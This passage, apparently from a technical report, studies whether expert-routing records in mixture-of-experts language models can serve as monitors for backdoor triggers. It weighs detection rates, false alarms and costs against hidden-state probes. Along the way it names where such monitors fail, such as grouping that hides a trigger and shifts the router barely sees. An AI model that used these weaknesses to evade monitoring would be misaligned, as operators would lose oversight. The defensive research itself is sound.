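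Li and Wicker raised the average AUROC to 0.749 by replacing the standard router with one that also estimates its own uncertainty, which took about 1% more computation. By the same calculation, flagging 10% of familiar questions would then catch 37% of unfamiliar ones. An operator would have to fine-tune the model to use this method, and the fine-tuning could change the behaviour the operator wants to monitor. Li and Wicker also caution that their methods do not by themselves prevent triggered backdoors.

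Harmful requests seem to shift routing in some models. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares how often each expert processes harmful and harmless prompts. The differences were concentrated in a few experts in OLMoE and in a GPT-OSS model with 32 experts per layer, but spread more evenly in Mixtral, which has only eight per layer. This does not show that a monitor could recognise a single harmful request, because the differences are averages over many prompts, and harmful prompts also tend to have their own topics and vocabulary.

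*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) studies routing in MoE models with planted backdoors, but no one seems to have published a test of a detector that uses routing to find unknown triggers.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests several detectors that use hidden states, an alternative to expert choices, on language models with backdoors. Once a model had fully learned a simple trigger, these detectors achieved AUROCs above 0.94. In a harder case, the detector based on Mahalanobis distance performed close to random guessing, even though the backdoor worked reliably. The paper's own method, which does not rely on distances between hidden states, was nearly perfect in that case.

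The hidden state may have contained the information despite that failure, because a distance over thousands of components can miss a small shift. Reading router scores would reduce the number of components to 384, but this helps only when the trigger affects the directions the router uses to choose experts. In the Gaussian example used earlier, the AUROC over all 7,168 components was 0.52. A distance over the router's 384 dimensions raises it to about 0.59 if the same shift lies entirely within them. If the shift points in a random direction, the AUROC falls to 0.505 because the router scores reflect so little of it.

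### Rare documents and false alarms

A monitor built on routing will also respond to ordinary differences between texts. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a small network that identified the exact token 63.1% of the time from that token's expert choices alone, so much of the routing record reflects which token the model is processing. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) summarises earlier findings that OLMoE's routing varies with subject and vocabulary, while Mixtral's varies less with subject. How similar routing is across languages also depends on the layer.

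A contract in Icelandic may activate rarely used experts even when nothing is wrong. If unusual but harmless documents make up 2% of traffic and half of them exceed the threshold, they alone produce 10,000 false alarms per million requests.

The most direct correction is to compare each token with earlier uses of the same token. Many tokens are too rare for reliable frequencies, so the team could blend each token's own record with the overall average:

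$$\hat q(e \mid v) = \frac{n_{e,v} + m\,q_e}{n_v + m}$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of expert selections recorded for token $v$ in a given layer, $n_{e,v}$ is the number that went to expert $e$, and $m$ sets how much evidence is needed to outweigh the average. Suppose half of a token's selections go to an expert that usually receives 0.3%, and $m$ is 1,000. After 80 selections the estimate is 4%, and after 8,000 it is 44%. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and Kimi K2's 23,040 experts, the table would have 4.6 billion entries. Most would be zero, and the nonzero entries could stay in host memory.

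Token identity doesn't account for topic or language, because the same word can be routed to different experts in different contexts. An operator could sort requests by language, document type and length, and give each group its own reference sample and threshold. The operator would need about 10,000 ordinary requests per group to set a threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate and have ten requests above it. For 100 groups, that is about a million requests, and the rarest groups will still have too few.

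Grouping can also hide the trigger. If the trigger is a certain kind of document, a reference sample of such documents will contain the triggered behaviour, which will then score as normal. The team should therefore also keep the ungrouped score and have someone look at small groups that differ strongly from the rest of the traffic.

InnerExpert's results show that a threshold can transfer poorly between kinds of request. Fonseca and colleagues set the threshold for the XGBoost version on their training questions. For Gemma's tokens, its F1 score was 0.78 on later questions from the same source, but between 0.12 and 0.18 on the other four datasets. The AUROC on those four remained between 0.68 and 0.80, so the classifier still ranked tokens fairly well, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

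InnerExpert, *RouteVerify*, and Li and Wicker's test all used benchmark questions or reasoning problems, so none gives a false positive rate for diverse live traffic.

### A routing filter or a hidden-state probe

The small size of a routing record makes it tempting as a first filter, with a hidden-state probe checking only the requests it flags. If the filter costs $c_1$ and passes on a share $f$ of requests to a check that costs $c_2$, it saves money only when

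$$c_1 < (1 - f)\,c_2$$

If recording expert choices reduces throughput by 2% and the filter passes 10% of requests to a second check, the filter helps only if running that check on every request would reduce throughput by more than about 2.2%. A linear probe on one layer may fall below that threshold, because it reads activations at only one point, while recording expert choices requires a copy in every MoE layer. The filter could therefore slow the server as much as running the probe on every request.

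The filter would also miss about three quarters of unfamiliar requests if it sent 10% of all requests to the probe, given the AUROC that Li and Wicker measured for standard router entropy. In addition, the server may no longer have the hidden states of flagged requests when the complete record arrives, and would then have to process those requests again.

A routing filter saves more when the second check is a separate language model that adds 25% to the cost of every request it reads. If the filter passed on 10% of requests, the total added cost would be about 4.5%. But a single-layer anomaly score could replace the filter, and Du and colleagues' comparison suggests that the hidden state holds more information than the expert list from the same layer.

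Routing data is more useful on servers that already record it, as many do for reinforcement learning, because computing a routing score then adds only some CPU work. The score could also complement a single-layer probe, which may miss changes that occur mostly in other layers. The team could test this with planted triggers by comparing the probe alone with the probe and routing score together at the same false positive rate.

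Stored routing records could be more useful after an incident than before one. If the operator learns that a request triggered a backdoor, it can search the past week's records for requests with similar routing and rerun them with hidden-state extraction turned on. Many false matches would be acceptable, because the search happens once and no user is waiting for the result.
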